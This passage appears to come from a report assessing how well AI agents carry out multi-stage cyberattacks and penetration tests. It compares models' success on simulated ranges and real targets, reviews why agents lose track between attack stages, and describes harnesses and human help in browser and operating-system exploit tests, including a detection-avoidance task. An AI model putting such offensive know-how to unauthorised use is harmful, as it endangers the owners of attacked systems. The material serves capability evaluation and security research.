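GPT-5.6 Sol was good at most of the separate tasks but failed nearly three quarters of the whole attacks. This resembles the composition experiments, in which models that had practised single operations did badly on sequences. But the two sets of tasks were different, so some of the drop may only reflect harder steps in the whole attacks. GPT-6 Astra's score on whole attacks was more than double GPT-5.6 Sol's. Testing only the separate tasks would have missed most of this improvement, because two of the three scores on them had little room to rise and the third, for avoiding detection, barely changed.

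Irregular also gave the models 226 challenges on real software and hardware, with no planted flaw and no prepared route. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Neither solved any of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no success against a fully hardened target. The solved challenges are stronger evidence of transfer than success on a range, where the designers made sure a route exists.

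### Losing track between stages

Five researchers at California State University, San Bernardino, reviewed 111 experimental studies from 2025 and 2026 on AI agents that carry out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks meant to reveal weaknesses (Markovic, 2026, *AI agents in penetration tests keep stumbling at the same spot*). They found that agents could handle individual stages but often lost track of information between them. An agent might remember a password but connect it with the wrong account, or keep relying on a route through the network that no longer worked. In PentestEval, one of the benchmarks they cite, agents completed the whole process 31% of the time.

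Some of these are failures of memory, and an agent that makes them may still understand the system well. But the review also found agents that took plausible-looking output as proof that an action had worked, and agents that couldn't recover when an action failed. Those failures are more worrying, because an agent that understood the system would have some idea of what success should look like and what to check when an action didn't succeed.

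An agent's picture of the network is a small-scale model in Craik's sense, and it has to change when the network does. An agent can understand each kind of weakness in general and still fail because its picture of this network is out of date. When agents fail to move from one computer to another, the reviewers trace most of those failures to this cause. A single program on a test machine changes much less during an attack, which may partly explain why agents do well on benchmarks such as ExploitBench.

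Better software around the model may solve much of the problem. Markovic mentions a research system, Incalmo, that reached its targets in 37 of 40 simulated networks, while the best comparison system succeeded in three. If Incalmo's advantage comes from its software, then a harness can keep track of a network for a model. The reviewers also recommend that the model carrying out an action not decide whether the action succeeded.

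The review is a poor guide to the strongest agents at the end of 2026. It covers studies of many systems over two years, and some of the models were presumably much weaker than GPT-6.2 Astra, which completed 12 attempts. An agent that regularly lost its way would be unlikely to do that. But the strongest agents may still have this weakness to some degree. GPT-6 Astra failed about 41% of Irregular's multi-stage attacks, and in a simulated network without defenders, an agent has plenty of time to notice that its information is out of date and collect it again.

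### How much help the agents had

A chain is weaker evidence about an agent if a person suggested it or pointed out which flaws to combine. In most of the main published cases, people gave little such help, though they chose the targets and prepared the tools.

| Case | What people supplied | Human help during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Lee and Brumley's main experiment | The flaw, its repair, debugging tools and feedback on 16 capabilities | None |
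| Carlini and colleagues' searches for new flaws | The source code and a one-paragraph request | None in almost all cases |
| OpenAI's expert-led tests | The source code, tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents | Supervision only |
| AISI's Zero Energy range | The simulated network, including the accidental head start | None |

In Carlini and colleagues' simple harness, the model first ranked files by how likely they were to contain flaws. Many copies of the model then searched different files, and another copy checked whether each reported flaw was real and important. Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers without security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a complete exploit by morning. The harness therefore contributed organisation and repeated attempts, but no expert knowledge of the targets.

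OpenAI's tests set stricter limits on human guidance. Experts watched GPT-6 Astra for safety and checked its results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas or steer it away from dead ends, which researchers who work with agents normally do. The model had to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser and in the core of an operating system, and it succeeded at both.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes an exploit chain in the operating-system test that combined several vulnerabilities, but the company's system card says that the model found several and used one of them to complete the exploit. If the system card is right, this isn't evidence that the model combined separate vulnerabilities, though the exploit may still have combined several primitives.

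The browser test included an unplanned check of transfer. GPT-6 Astra's first working chain took 29 hours, but the experts discovered that the test version of the browser lacked some of the usual defences. They asked the model to adapt the chain to the official release, and it succeeded after another 12 hours. A memorised sequence would probably have failed when the defences changed, so the model must have either understood enough of its chain to revise it or searched effectively for replacement parts. An attempt on the official release without the first chain would have shown how much time the earlier work saved.
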